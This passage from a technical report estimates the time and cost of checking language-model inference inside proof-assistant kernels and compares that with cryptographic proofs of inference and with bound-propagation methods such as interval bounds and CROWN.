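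|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Lean, packed integers | 6–11 s, under $0.001 | 1.2–2.1 h, $0.06–0.11 | 0.4 GB | Neither |
| GPT-2 small | Rocq native code, floats | 15 s, under $0.001 | 3.9 h, $0.21 | 1 GB | Neither |
| GPT-2 small | Lean, separate integers | 24–50 min, $0.03–0.09 | 15–32 days, $24–81 | 3–11 GB | Time |
| 1 billion, dense | Lean, packed integers | 14–24 s, under $0.001 | 2.8–4.9 h, $0.19–0.33 | 3.5 GB | Neither |
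| 1 billion, dense | Rocq native code, floats | 1.5 min, $0.002 | 25 h, $2.20 | 8 GB | Neither |
| 1 billion, dense | Rocq bytecode, floats | 4.4 min, $0.007 | 3 days, $6.40 | 8 GB | Neither |
| 1 billion, dense | Lean, separate integers | 2.4–5.1 h, $0.40–2.50 | 99–208 days, $400–2,400 | 24–88 GB | Time |
| 1 billion, dense | Lean, emulated floats | 17 h to 3.6 days, $3–42 | 1.9–9.5 years, $2,800–41,000 | 24–88 GB | Time |
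| 14 billion, dense | Lean, packed integers | 4–6 min, $0.02–0.03 | 2.6–4.4 days, $18–31 | 49 GB | Neither |
| 14 billion, dense | Rocq native code, floats | 25 min, $0.25 | 17 days, $250 | 112 GB | Time |
| 14 billion, dense | Lean, separate integers | 1.6–3.4 days, $67–510 | 4.4–9.3 years, $67,000–510,000 | 0.3–1.2 TB | Time |
| Mistral Large 4 | Lean, packed integers | 13–22 min, $0.20–0.34 | 9–15 days, $4,000–6,800 | 3.7 TB | Memory |
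| Mistral Large 4 | Rocq native code, floats | 1.4 h, $2.90 | 60 days, $60,000 | 8.4 TB | Memory |
| Mistral Large 4 | Lean, separate integers | 6–12 days, $800–6,200 | 16–33 years, $17–132 million | 25–92 TB | Memory |

(All times are for a single processor core. The times for packed integers in the two largest models scale up the one-billion model's time in proportion to multiply-adds. This probably overstates them, because activations grow more slowly than weights. For one token of Mistral Large 4, the cost includes memory for the active weights only. The emulated floats have 16 bits for each stored weight.)

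Mistral Large 4 is limited by memory because its weights alone take more than 1 TB. For the other models, time is usually the tighter limit, but only if the kernel can free memory as it works. In one large Lean theorem, the one-billion-parameter model's intermediate results would take 17 to 35 TB for a single token. At the rate of the GF(3) matrix test, they would fill 1 TB of memory in about nine minutes.

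The times also exclude loading the weights. Lean's official kernel takes about 18 µs per line to process mathlib. At that rate, a billion weights on a billion lines would take five hours to load, as long as the forward pass. Plain numbers probably load faster, since much of the time for mathlib goes into checking proofs. Packed columns largely avoid the problem because the billion-parameter model would need only about 176,000 columns.

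### When the cost grows faster than the model

The table assumes that time is proportional to the number of multiply-adds. The Cholesky test provides some evidence for this, since the time per multiply-add in Rocq's bytecode machine barely depended on the size of the matrix. But this evidence is only for the arithmetic, which is one part of checking a proof, and a forward pass through the one-billion-parameter model has about 80 times as many multiply-adds as the largest matrix in that test required.

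Elsewhere in a proof assistant, costs often grow much faster than the input. Gross (2021), in *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*, describes an example from Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates verified code for cryptography. The program produced C code for arithmetic on large numbers, each split into several machine words. The amount of code grew in proportion to the number of words, at three lines per word, but the time to generate and check it grew exponentially:

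| Machine words | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 14 seconds |
| 4 | Just under a minute |
| 8 | About 20 hours |
| 17 | More than 4,000 millennia (extrapolated) |

In the largest examples that Gross tested, generating the code took 14 seconds out of about 211 hours. Coq spent the rest of the time confirming that the code matched the output of the verified generator. To compare the two expressions, Coq had to choose which definitions to unfold first, and its default choice was bad. Gross fixed this with a 21-character command that changes the order. The curve that Gross fitted to the new times gives about four minutes for 17 words, although it is still exponential.

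A theorem about a network could have the same problem if both sides of an equation contain an unevaluated part of the network. If the kernel unfolds the wrong side first, it might repeat much of the forward pass just to confirm that two identical expressions are equal. The risk is lower when one side is a plain number, which can't be unfolded.

The form of the theorem can also affect checking time. Gross timed proofs of n trivial statements joined by "and". Each step of such a proof repeats all the statements still to come, so the proof's size grows with the square of n, and checking took about 0.85 µs × n². Processing one token with the one-billion-parameter model produces about 425,000 outputs from weight matrices. If the theorem listed each output as a separate statement, checking the list alone would take about 43 hours, provided the formula still holds at 200 times the size Gross measured.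 Joining the statements in pairs, then joining those pairs in pairs, and so on, would reduce the growth to roughly n·log n.

Giving each intermediate result a name and reusing that name can still be slow in some kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/let-ladder"* has 2,000 nested definitions, with an addition between each and the next, and an innermost expression that uses all the names. A kernel that substitutes each definition into everything below it has to go through the remaining expression 2,000 times, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of names. Other kernels record each definition once and look it up when its name occurs, so the work grows in proportion to the number of names.

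The official kernel takes 1.01 seconds for this test and nano-lean 2.75 ms. Scaled up to 425,000 names, the gap becomes enormous:

```
ratio of sizes:          425,000 ÷ 2,000      ≈ 212
official kernel, time:   212² × 0.98 s        ≈ 12 hours
official kernel, memory: 212² × 238 MB        ≈ 11 TB
nano-lean, time:         212 × 2.75 ms        ≈ 0.6 seconds
```

The official kernel's figures exclude start-up. A network written in this form would need few resources on one kernel and more memory than most computers have on another, although both accept the same theorem. A nightly build of the official kernel from November 2026 runs the test in less than half the time that version 4.35.0 takes, so the problem may shrink as Lean develops.

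File size does not predict such growth. In Lean Kernel Arena, the tests magma-list-deep-n21 and magma-list-deep-n36 appear from their names to be the same problem at two sizes, and both files are 1.2 MB. The official kernel takes 2.7 seconds and 0.7 GB to check n21, but 35.5 seconds and 7.8 GB to check n36.

Gross and Erbsen report in *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* that finding such bottlenecks requires detailed knowledge of the proof assistant and almost never any knowledge of the theorem. They add that Coq does not check even linear-size proofs in linear time, although this should be possible in theory. In *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, Gross, Erbsen and colleagues propose redesigning proof assistants' basic operations around how their performance scales. Rosario built a prototype, described in *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine* (2025). Most of this work concerns the software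 that constructs proofs, which a proof by computation hardly uses, so the Cholesky test is probably the better guide for a forward pass, though it covers only Rocq's fast engines.

### Recursion depth

A kernel can also run out of stack, the memory that tracks a program's unfinished calls. The function `dot` adds its first product only after summing all the others, so a unit with 6,656 inputs leaves 6,656 additions pending. Lean's official kernel can handle that many, since it passes the Church numeral test, which has a reduction depth of 14,520. A kernel called mini crashed on that test in an earlier round of the Arena.

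A whole forward pass goes deeper because Lean's kernel works from the outside in, so sums in all 15 layers can be unfinished at once. Adding the lengths of the longest sums in each matrix product gives a depth of about 12,750 levels per layer and 190,000 for the model, 13 times the depth of the Church numeral test.

Splitting each list in half, adding up the halves separately and repeating this within each half keeps the nesting shallow. A sum of 6,656 products is then only 13 levels deep. Carrying a running total may not help in Lean, because the kernel can pass the total along unevaluated, with the additions still pending inside it.

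### One lemma per block

Splitting the forward pass into lemmas solves most of these problems. Suppose that a₀ is the input vector and that an ordinary program has computed the vector aₖ after each layer k. The proof then consists of one lemma for each layer and a short final step:

```
lemma 1:    layer₁(a₀)  = a₁
lemma 2:    layer₂(a₁)  = a₂
...
lemma 15:   layer₁₅(a₁₄) = a₁₅
theorem:    net(a₀) = output(a₁₅)
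```

Every aₖ is a list of plain numbers. Nobody has to trust the program that computed them, because the kernel rejects a lemma if a single number is wrong. In the final step, the kernel replaces layer₁(a₀) by a₁, then layer₂(a₁) by a₂, and so on. To keep it from repeating the computation here, as Coq did in Gross's example, the programmer should mark the layers as definitions that the kernel unfolds last or not at all. (One more lemma evaluates the output scores.)

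The time now grows in proportion to the number of lemmas, as long as the lemmas stay the same size. Memory limits how large each lemma can be. A single layer of the one-billion-parameter model has 44 million weights, and without packing, its intermediate results would need 0.8 to 1.8 TB. A machine with 64 GB can handle about 1.6 million multiply-adds at a time, or almost 1,000 units with 1,664 inputs each. The whole forward pass then takes about 550 lemmas of 16 to 34 seconds each. With packed columns, one lemma per matrix product is enough.

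The lemmas don't depend on each other's proofs, only on the numbers in their statements, so separate computers can check them at the same time. With 550 machines, the unpacked forward pass would take about half a minute plus the time to load the weights. A finished answer can also be checked in parallel, because all its tokens are known in advance. 1,000 cores could check a 1,000-token answer from the one-billion-parameter model in 2.4 to 5 hours instead of 99 to 208 days.

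In return, the proof has to store the intermediate values:

| What the lemmas store, one-billion model | Numbers | Packed, 28 bits each | As a Lean list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors between layers, one token | 27,000 | 0.1 MB | 2–7 MB |
| All outputs of weight matrices, one token | 425,000 | 1.5 MB | 31–112 MB |
| Keys and values for 1,000 tokens | 50 million | 175 MB | 1.2–4.4 GB |

(The first two rows assume that the numbers in a list share no nodes. Keys and values have 8 bits, so their lists can share nodes as the weights do.) Even the keys and values take up only about a twentieth as much space as the weights. Very small lemmas would be a mistake because, with one for every unit, the final theorem would have to combine 425,000 of them, and Gross's quadratic growth could come back.

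Splitting also makes large models much cheaper to run, since no machine has to hold all the weights. A 1,000-token answer from Mistral Large 4 still takes 16 to 33 years of computing time in Lean with separate integers, but on machines with 64 GB, the cost falls from at least $17 million to between $50,000 and $106,000. With packed columns, each machine needs only about 8 GB, and the answer costs between $19 and $33, or 2 to 3 cents per token. Mistral AI charges $2.10 for a million output tokens, so a kernel-checked token would still cost roughly 9,000 to 16,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

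### Low, middle and high estimates

For one token of the one-billion model in Lean's kernel, with a context of 1,000 tokens and the proof split into lemmas, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Assumptions | Time on one core | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8-bit integers in packed columns | 14 seconds | Under $0.001 |
| Middle | 8-bit integers, separate multiply-adds at 15 µs | 3.7 hours | About $1 |
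| High | Emulated floats at 350 µs | 3.6 days | About $40 |

The middle estimate assumes a program without packing, because the times for packed columns are calculated, not measured. If those times are accurate, the low estimate is more accurate for integer models. Rocq's 1.5 minutes lies between the two estimates and is based on a measured speed, but it relies on a larger trusted computing base.

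Changing one assumption of the middle estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Range | Time for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of numbers | Packed integers to emulated floats | 14 s to 3.6 days |
| Proof assistant | Rocq native code instead of Lean | 1.5 min |
| Time per reduction step | A third to three times 0.7 µs | 1.2–11 h |
| Form of the theorem | One nested definition for each output, no lemmas | About 16 h |
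| Steps per multiply-add | 14 to 30 | 2.4–5.1 h |
| Context length | 100 to 10,000 tokens | 3.5–5.5 h |

The representation of numbers has the largest effect, a factor of about 22,000. The choice of model matters less, since Mistral Large 4 needs only about 350 times as many multiply-adds per token as GPT-2 small. Lean's kernel could check a token from Mistral Large 4 in 13 to 22 minutes with packed integers, but would need 3 to 14 hours to check one from GPT-2 small with emulated floats.

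## Can a short certificate replace the computation?

The estimates so far assume that the kernel repeats the network's arithmetic. An untrusted program running on fast hardware could instead produce a certificate that lets the kernel skip most of this arithmetic. The claim to be proved would still be that a particular model gives a particular output on a particular input.

### Why a checker has to read the weights

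Without preparation, no certificate helps much. Suppose a checker accepts the claim y = Wx without reading some weight in W whose input is not zero. Changing that weight changes one entry of Wx, but the checker reads the same data as before, so it still accepts the old y, which is now wrong. A checker that never accepts a false claim therefore has to read every weight that can affect the result. It can skip weights whose input is zero and experts that the router did not pick, but in a dense model it still has to read nearly all the weights.

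Reading accounts for a large part of a kernel's work. Lean needs 14 to 30 reduction steps for an integer multiply-add, and four of them go into walking along the lists. If the kernel still had to read every weight, even a perfect certificate could make the check at most 3.5 to 7.5 times faster.

To save more, somebody has to process the weights once, before the claims arrive, and reuse the result for many inputs.

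### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products in 1977 that works this way. Let W have n rows and k columns, and let all arithmetic be modulo a prime p, so that there are p possible values. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a list r of n random numbers.
2. Compute s = rW, which takes n × k multiply-adds. This is the preparation, and it doesn't depend on the input.
3. For each input x and claimed output y, compare r·y with s·x. This takes n + k multiply-adds.

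A correct output always passes, because r·(Wx) = (rW)·x. If y is wrong, the difference d = y − Wx has a nonzero entry, say d₁. The output passes only if r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ = 0. Whatever the other random numbers are, exactly one of the p possible values of r₁ makes this sum zero, so a wrong output passes with probability 1/p.

For the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1) and the inputs 5 and 6, the correct outputs are 28 and 26. With p = 101 and r = (7, 20), the test looks like this:

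```
preparation:    s = (7·2 + 20·4, 7·3 + 20·1) = (94, 41)
s·x:            94·5 + 41·6  = 716, remainder 9
r·y, correct:   7·28 + 20·26 = 716, remainder 9
r·y, wrong:     7·28 + 20·27 = 736, remainder 29
```

The test catches the wrong output (28, 27). But anyone who knows r can construct a wrong output that passes. Adding 20 to the first correct value and subtracting 7 from the second changes r·y by 7·20 − 20·7 = 0, so (48, 19) passes too. So whoever supplies y must not learn r until y is final.

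*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applies the test to neural networks. Its trusted component is a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. Enclaves are slow, so an untrusted graphics processor computes the matrix products and the enclave tests the results. The enclave evaluates the activation functions itself, which is only about 1.5% of the work for the image classifier VGG16.

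Because the enclave can keep r and s secret, it can use them again for later inputs. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same r for n tests raises the probability of missing an error by at most a factor of n. The enclave also needs only r and s, not the weights, which reduces VGG16's memory from 550 MB to 36 MB. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running everything in the enclave.

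In Lean's kernel, the test would save far more than that compared with separate multiply-adds. The matrices of the one-billion-parameter model have about 425,000 rows and 176,000 columns in total, so testing all the products for one token takes 601,000 multiply-adds instead of 831 million. At 10 to 21 µs each, that is 6 to 13 seconds instead of 2.3 to 4.8 hours. Computing the same products with packed columns takes 1.8 to 2.6 seconds, plus a few seconds for unpacking, so the random test is no faster than packing.

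The two methods are closely related. If r is the list 1, B, B², … instead of random numbers, each entry of s is exactly a packed column, and r·y is the packed sum of the outputs. As long as every output is smaller than B, this version of the test is never wrong and needs no secret, but the entries of s are much longer. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a packed column has 114,688 bits and still contains every weight in that column. With random 64-bit numbers, an entry of s has about 84 bits, and some wrong outputs pass because the entries lose so much information about the weights.

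Freivalds' test mainly saves memory. It doesn't help with softmax, normalisation or activation functions, which take more time than multiplying by the weights once the columns are packed.

### What a kernel can prove about a random test

Unlike Slalom's enclave, a kernel can't keep data secret, because its proofs are files that anyone can read and recheck. It also has no source of random numbers, since reduction always gives the same result.

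The kernel can still check two theorems. The first is that, for every matrix W, input x and wrong output y, at most 1/p of the possible lists r let y pass. The kernel checks this once, without computing with any weights. The second is that r·y equals s·x for the particular r and y in a recorded run.

The two theorems together do not imply y = Wx, because the recorded r might be one of the few that let a wrong y pass. To conclude that y is almost certainly right, a person has to believe that somebody picked r at random after y was final, which a kernel can't check.

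A hash function can replace the secret. It turns data of any length into a short, seemingly random number, so the prover can be required to compute r by hashing y. If the prover then changes y, r changes too. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transform. It has two drawbacks for Freivalds' test:

- A new r requires a new s = rW, so the preparation is no longer reusable. A long answer can share one r across all its tokens, but the kernel still has to go through all the weights once.
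- A dishonest prover can try many outputs until one happens to pass. Slalom's prime is about 2²⁴, so this would take roughly 17 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can make quickly.

### How a cryptographic proof of inference works

With a succinct proof, the verifier doesn't have to go through the weights for every answer. Succinct proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. Chabanne, Keuffer and Molva apply it to a network's matrix products in *Embedded Proofs for Verifiable Neural Networks*, and use a more general proof system for ReLU.

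As an example, take the polynomial P(a, b) = 2 + b + 3ab. The prover claims that its values at the four points where a and b are 0 or 1 add up to 13. Again, all arithmetic is modulo 101:

1. The prover adds up the values over b only and sends the result, 5 + 3a. The verifier inserts 0 and 1 for a, gets 5 and 8, and checks that they add up to 13.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 10. The claim is now that P(10, 0) + P(10, 1) = 5 + 3·10 = 35.
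3. The prover sends P(10, b) = 2 + 31b. The verifier checks that 2 + 33 = 35 and picks a random b, say 4. The claim is now that P(10, 4) = 2 + 31·4 = 126, or 25 modulo 101.
4. The verifier computes P(10, 4) directly and also gets 25.

A prover who falsely claims that the total is 14 has to send a line that differs from the true one in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line gives the true value at the verifier's random point with probability at most 1/101. If it gives a wrong value, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round.

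An output of a 4,096-input layer is a sum of 4,096 = 2¹² terms, so checking it takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial, built from all the weights, at one random point. Computing this value directly would mean reading all the weights again, so the prover supplies it, with evidence that it matches a commitment.

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large amount of data. In hash-based systems, the model's owner first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which spreads every weight over a longer list of numbers. If the code doubles the length, the lists for two different sets of weights differ in at least half of their positions, so comparing a few hundred random positions is enough to tell them apart without reading every weight. The owner then hashes the list in pieces, hashes pairs of these hashes, and continues until a single hash is left.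 This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. To show that a number is in a certain position, the prover supplies the hashes along one path through the tree.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a third building block, the lookup argument, for functions such as the exponentials in softmax. A lookup argument proves that every input-output pair the prover used appears in a fixed table.

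The prover has to run the model with integers, commit to the intermediate values, and carry out the sumchecks and lookups. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups for running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The verifier recomputes the random challenges by hashing and checks the short sums and the Merkle paths.

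### What the proofs cost today

Early measurements of the overhead used very small networks. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked six proof systems and put the overhead at around 1,000 times the original computation. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Cao and colleagues' timings, 0.6 seconds for the proof and 0.008 seconds for the forward pass, imply a factor of 75.

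Proving has become much faster for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that takes 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, takes 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and then 803 seconds to prove a forward pass. Xia and colleagues report that the pass covers 2,048 tokens, so proving takes about 0.4 seconds per token.

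Two systems from November 2026 are faster still on larger models. Sable proves complete answers, including the choice of each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. The start-up Attestable has published results for Gemma 4 31B, but according to noze, it has not named its proof system or published a security analysis.

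| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per forward pass | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s |

(The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). All provers except zkLLM's ran on a single modern data-centre or workstation GPU.)

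FlashProve reaches its full speed only when it handles requests in batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists 111 tokens per second for 24 requests at a time but 17 for a single request. These rates also count the prompt's tokens. Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens.

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. FlashProve's commitment takes another 39 minutes, once per model. These overheads are small compared with a kernel's. The lowest estimate for a token from Mistral Large 4 in a kernel was roughly 9,000 times the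 ordinary price.

### Running the verifier inside a kernel

The verifier is an ordinary program, so a programmer can define it in Lean and have the kernel evaluate it on a particular proof. Solberg reports that for a 4,096-token proof, Sable's verifier computes 4.2 million compressions of the hash function BLAKE3, each processing a 64-byte block. This number matters most for how much computation the kernel has to do.

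A BLAKE3 compression has seven rounds, and each round applies a mixing function eight times. The mixing function adds, rotates and combines 32-bit numbers. Lean's kernel has to cut every sum back to 32 bits and build each rotation out of shifts, which by a hand count makes about 30 built-in operations. With two to three reduction steps for each operation, as in the integer version of softmax, the hashing costs:

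```
operations per compression:    7 × 8 × 30          = 1,680
steps per compression:         1,680 × 2 to 3.3    ≈ 3,400 to 5,600
time per compression:          at 0.7 µs per step  ≈ 2.4 to 3.9 ms
4.2 million compressions:                          ≈ 2.7 to 4.6 hours
```

The field operations are harder to count. If the whole proof consists of 4-byte numbers, there are about 35 million of them. If the verifier multiplies each one once by a challenge, it does 283 million multiplications, because Sable's commitment challenges have eight coordinates. At 4.2 to 8.4 µs each, these take 20 to 40 minutes, which brings the total to 3.1 to 5.2 hours. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds outside a kernel, and multiplying that by Tomar's ratio of 100 to 1,000 gives 0.5 to 5.3 hours, a range that contains this estimate.

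The table compares this with checking the same 4,096 tokens directly in Lean's kernel. The direct-check times for larger models are extrapolated from the one-billion-parameter model's time, in proportion to the number of weights.

| Method, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Time on one core | Data in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate multiply-adds | 42–87 years | 0.8–2.8 TB of weights |
| Packed columns | 24–41 days | 112 GB of weights |
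| Sable's verifier | 3.1–5.2 hours | 0.8–3.1 GB of proof |

Checking the cryptographic proof costs 28 to 47 cents at the same rental prices as before, with 8 GB of memory. For long answers, it is almost 200 times cheaper to check than packed columns. It may not be worth using for very short sequences, because the kernel could process about 22 tokens directly in the time it takes to check the proof.

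Computing the compressions in batches could probably reduce the hashing time considerably, though nobody seems to have tried it. Most of them belong to separate Merkle paths, so the kernel could pack the numbers from thousands of compressions into one long number and process them together, as it does with the columns of a matrix. At 1.5 ns per machine word, the arithmetic for all 4.2 million compressions would take about 11 seconds. Arranging the data could take another five to ten minutes.

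A different proof system might suit a kernel better. Sable uses 31-bit numbers because GPUs multiply them quickly, but Lean's kernel multiplies even 256-bit numbers in a single built-in step. zkLLM's proofs, which use elliptic curves and therefore need such large numbers, are more than 700 times smaller than Sable's. *NanoZK*, another system from 2026, has proofs of about 6.9 kB per layer, although noze notes that NanoZK's measurements of complete transformer blocks stop at a width of 128. A large quantum computer could break elliptic curves, however, while hash-based proofs would probably remain secure.

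Another option is recursion, in which the prover produces a second, smaller proof that the verifier accepted the first, and the kernel checks only the second. Only the part that handles BLAKE3 exists so far. Solberg built it, and it takes 2.8 µs per compression, or about 12 seconds for all 4.2 million.

### What the theorem rests on

The kernel evaluates the verifier and thereby proves that it accepts a particular proof for a particular commitment, prompt and answer. This is an ordinary theorem that needs no new axioms. Concluding that the model gave this answer requires three more things.

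The first is a soundness theorem, which bounds the probability that the protocol accepts a false claim. For Sable's protocol, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰³ in each round if the hash function returns truly random values.

The second is an assumption about the hash function. BLAKE3 is a fixed program whose outputs are not random, so the soundness theorem does not strictly apply to it. It has collisions, meaning different inputs with the same hash, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. Proofs of false claims that pass the verifier almost certainly exist too. The assumption is only that nobody can find such a proof with a realistic amount of computing.

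This makes it hard to state the assumption in a proof assistant. An axiom that BLAKE3 has no collisions would let anyone prove False with a short counting argument. A safer axiom would assert only that one particular proof's claim is true. Lean already does this for compiled evaluation, with one axiom for each result.

The third is a link between the commitment and the weights. A theorem about a 32-byte fingerprint can't be tied to a known model until somebody computes the fingerprint of that model's weights. Sable's weights are open, so anyone can do this with an ordinary program. Hashing 32 GB of weights inside Lean's kernel would take at least 14 to 23 days, because for this step the checker has to read every weight, but it would only have to be done once per model.

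The soundness theorem must also cover what the prover knows. Many sets of weights have the same fingerprint, so one that would give the claimed answer probably exists even if nobody has it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore requires knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes must have a valid record of the computation.

### Machine-checked soundness proofs

Researchers have begun to prove the soundness of these protocols in Lean. FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, the property that a proof reveals nothing about the weights. They also wrote a second verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the Lean verifier is slow but agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. Because it is a Lean definition, it is a natural starting point for evaluation inside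 the kernel, provided the kernel can unfold everything the verifier uses.

The developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand. The prover has not been formally verified, but an error in it can't make the verifier accept a false claim.

Song has written 28 Lean modules for FlashProve-Next, a separate project. The proofs have no gaps and don't use compiled evaluation. They cover the protocol's soundness but explicitly assume some cryptographic properties and the behaviour of GPU code. Sable has only pen-and-paper proofs so far, and Solberg lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

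Others are building components that later systems can share. *ArkLib* is a Lean library with formal versions of sumcheck, the Fiat–Shamir transform and several hash-based commitments. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets its specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal had an AI model formalise thirty pages of new arguments for a zero-knowledge compiler. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

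### The integer model and the deployed one

Most of these proofs are about an integer version of the model. Floating-point results can depend on the order of the additions and on which other requests the server is processing, so a deployed model may give different outputs for the same input. Solberg defines an integer function that fixes every rounding step, and the proof covers only this function.

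On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token under Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from that of the 16-bit original in 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve's model, it differs from the original's in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Since one different token can change everything after it, long answers will usually diverge. The different answers are not necessarily worse. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

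Finite fields add another risk, because arithmetic modulo p treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of p. An equation can therefore hold modulo p but be false for ordinary integers, and a dishonest prover could use this to change the computation. Sable's prime is just over 2 billion, and the sum in a softmax can reach about half of that, so every step needs a proof that both sides of its equation stay below p. A soundness theorem in Lean would have to include these bounds.

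*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) accepts the difference between integer and floating-point arithmetic for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove which operations the GPUs performed. Accepting it for inference is reasonable if the provider serves the integer model, but if the provider serves the floating-point model, an answer it computed honestly may have no valid proof.

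Song avoids the integer model by checking the original floating-point computation, with a permitted rounding error for each operation. But FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the computation. With its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

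## What does it cost to prove something about every input?

With a vocabulary of V tokens, a language model can receive Vⁿ different prompts of n tokens. A kernel could prove a property of all of them by running the model on each one. The one-billion-parameter model has a vocabulary of about 100,300 tokens, and Lean's kernel would need 6.5 to 11 seconds per token with packed columns and almost no context. Prompts that begin the same way can share the work for their beginning, so each prompt takes only one new forward pass:

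| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time on one core | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,300 | 7.5–13 days | $12–21 |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 2,100–3,500 years | $1.2–2.1 million |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 210–350 million years | $120–210 billion |

A kernel 100,000 times as fast could handle prompts only one token longer in the same time. The number of possible 1,000-token prompts has 5,002 digits.

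A proof about every input has to treat many inputs together. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can produce for inputs in a given region.

### Interval bounds

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lowest and one highest value for each unit. Suppose that a layer's inputs lie between the lists l and u. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. The layer's outputs then lie between l′ and u′, for which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formulas

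l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The product of a weight and an input is lowest at the lowest input if the weight is positive, and at the highest input if the weight is negative. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For the two-unit network, take the region in which x₁ lies between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 2:

```
                                  lowest               highest
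1 + 2·x₁ − x₂                     1 + 4 − 2 = 3        1 + 8 − 0 = 9
h₁, after ReLU                    3                    9
−1 − x₁ + 2·x₂                    −1 − 4 + 0 = −5      −1 − 2 + 4 = 1
h₂, after ReLU                    0                    1
−5 + 3·h₁ + 4·h₂                  −5 + 9 + 0 = 4       −5 + 27 + 4 = 26
```

This proves that the output is at most 26 everywhere in the region. The true range is from 5.5 to 22, so both bounds are loose. The bound of 26 comes from setting h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, but h₁ reaches 9 only at (4, 0) and h₂ reaches 1 only at (2, 2).

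### Linear bounds

CROWN avoids this mistake by expressing its bounds as linear functions of the input. The only obstacle is ReLU, and only for units whose input p can be either negative or positive. If p lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then two straight lines enclose ReLU:

α·p ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u·(p − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, only the second hidden unit needs these lines. Its input is p = −1 − x₁ + 2x₂, which lies between −5 and 1, so the upper line is (p + 5)/6. Substituting it into the output gives

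net(x₁, x₂) ≤ −5 + 3·(1 + 2x₁ − x₂) + 4·(p + 5)/6 = 2/3 + (16/3)·x₁ − (5/3)·x₂

The right side is largest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 22, the true maximum.

The lower bound depends on α. With α = 0 it is 4, and with α = 1 it is −2. With α = 3/8, the terms containing x₂ cancel, and what remains is

net(x₁, x₂) ≥ −3.5 + 4.5·x₁ ≥ 5.5

which is the true minimum. The method α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of optimisation that also trains networks. In larger networks, the best slopes usually still leave a gap.

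To close the gap, α,β-CROWN splits the region into two cases, p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0, so that ReLU is linear in each. For p ≥ 0, the example's output is −6 + 2x₁ + 5x₂. Its lowest value over the whole region is −2, at the point (2, 0), but p is −3 there, so the point is outside this case. α,β-CROWN includes the condition p ≥ 0 in the bound by subtracting β·p, where the multiplier β is at least 0. Since p is not negative in this case, the subtraction never raises the expression. With β = 5/2, the expression becomes −3.5 + 4.5·x₁ again, which proves a lower bound of 5.5.

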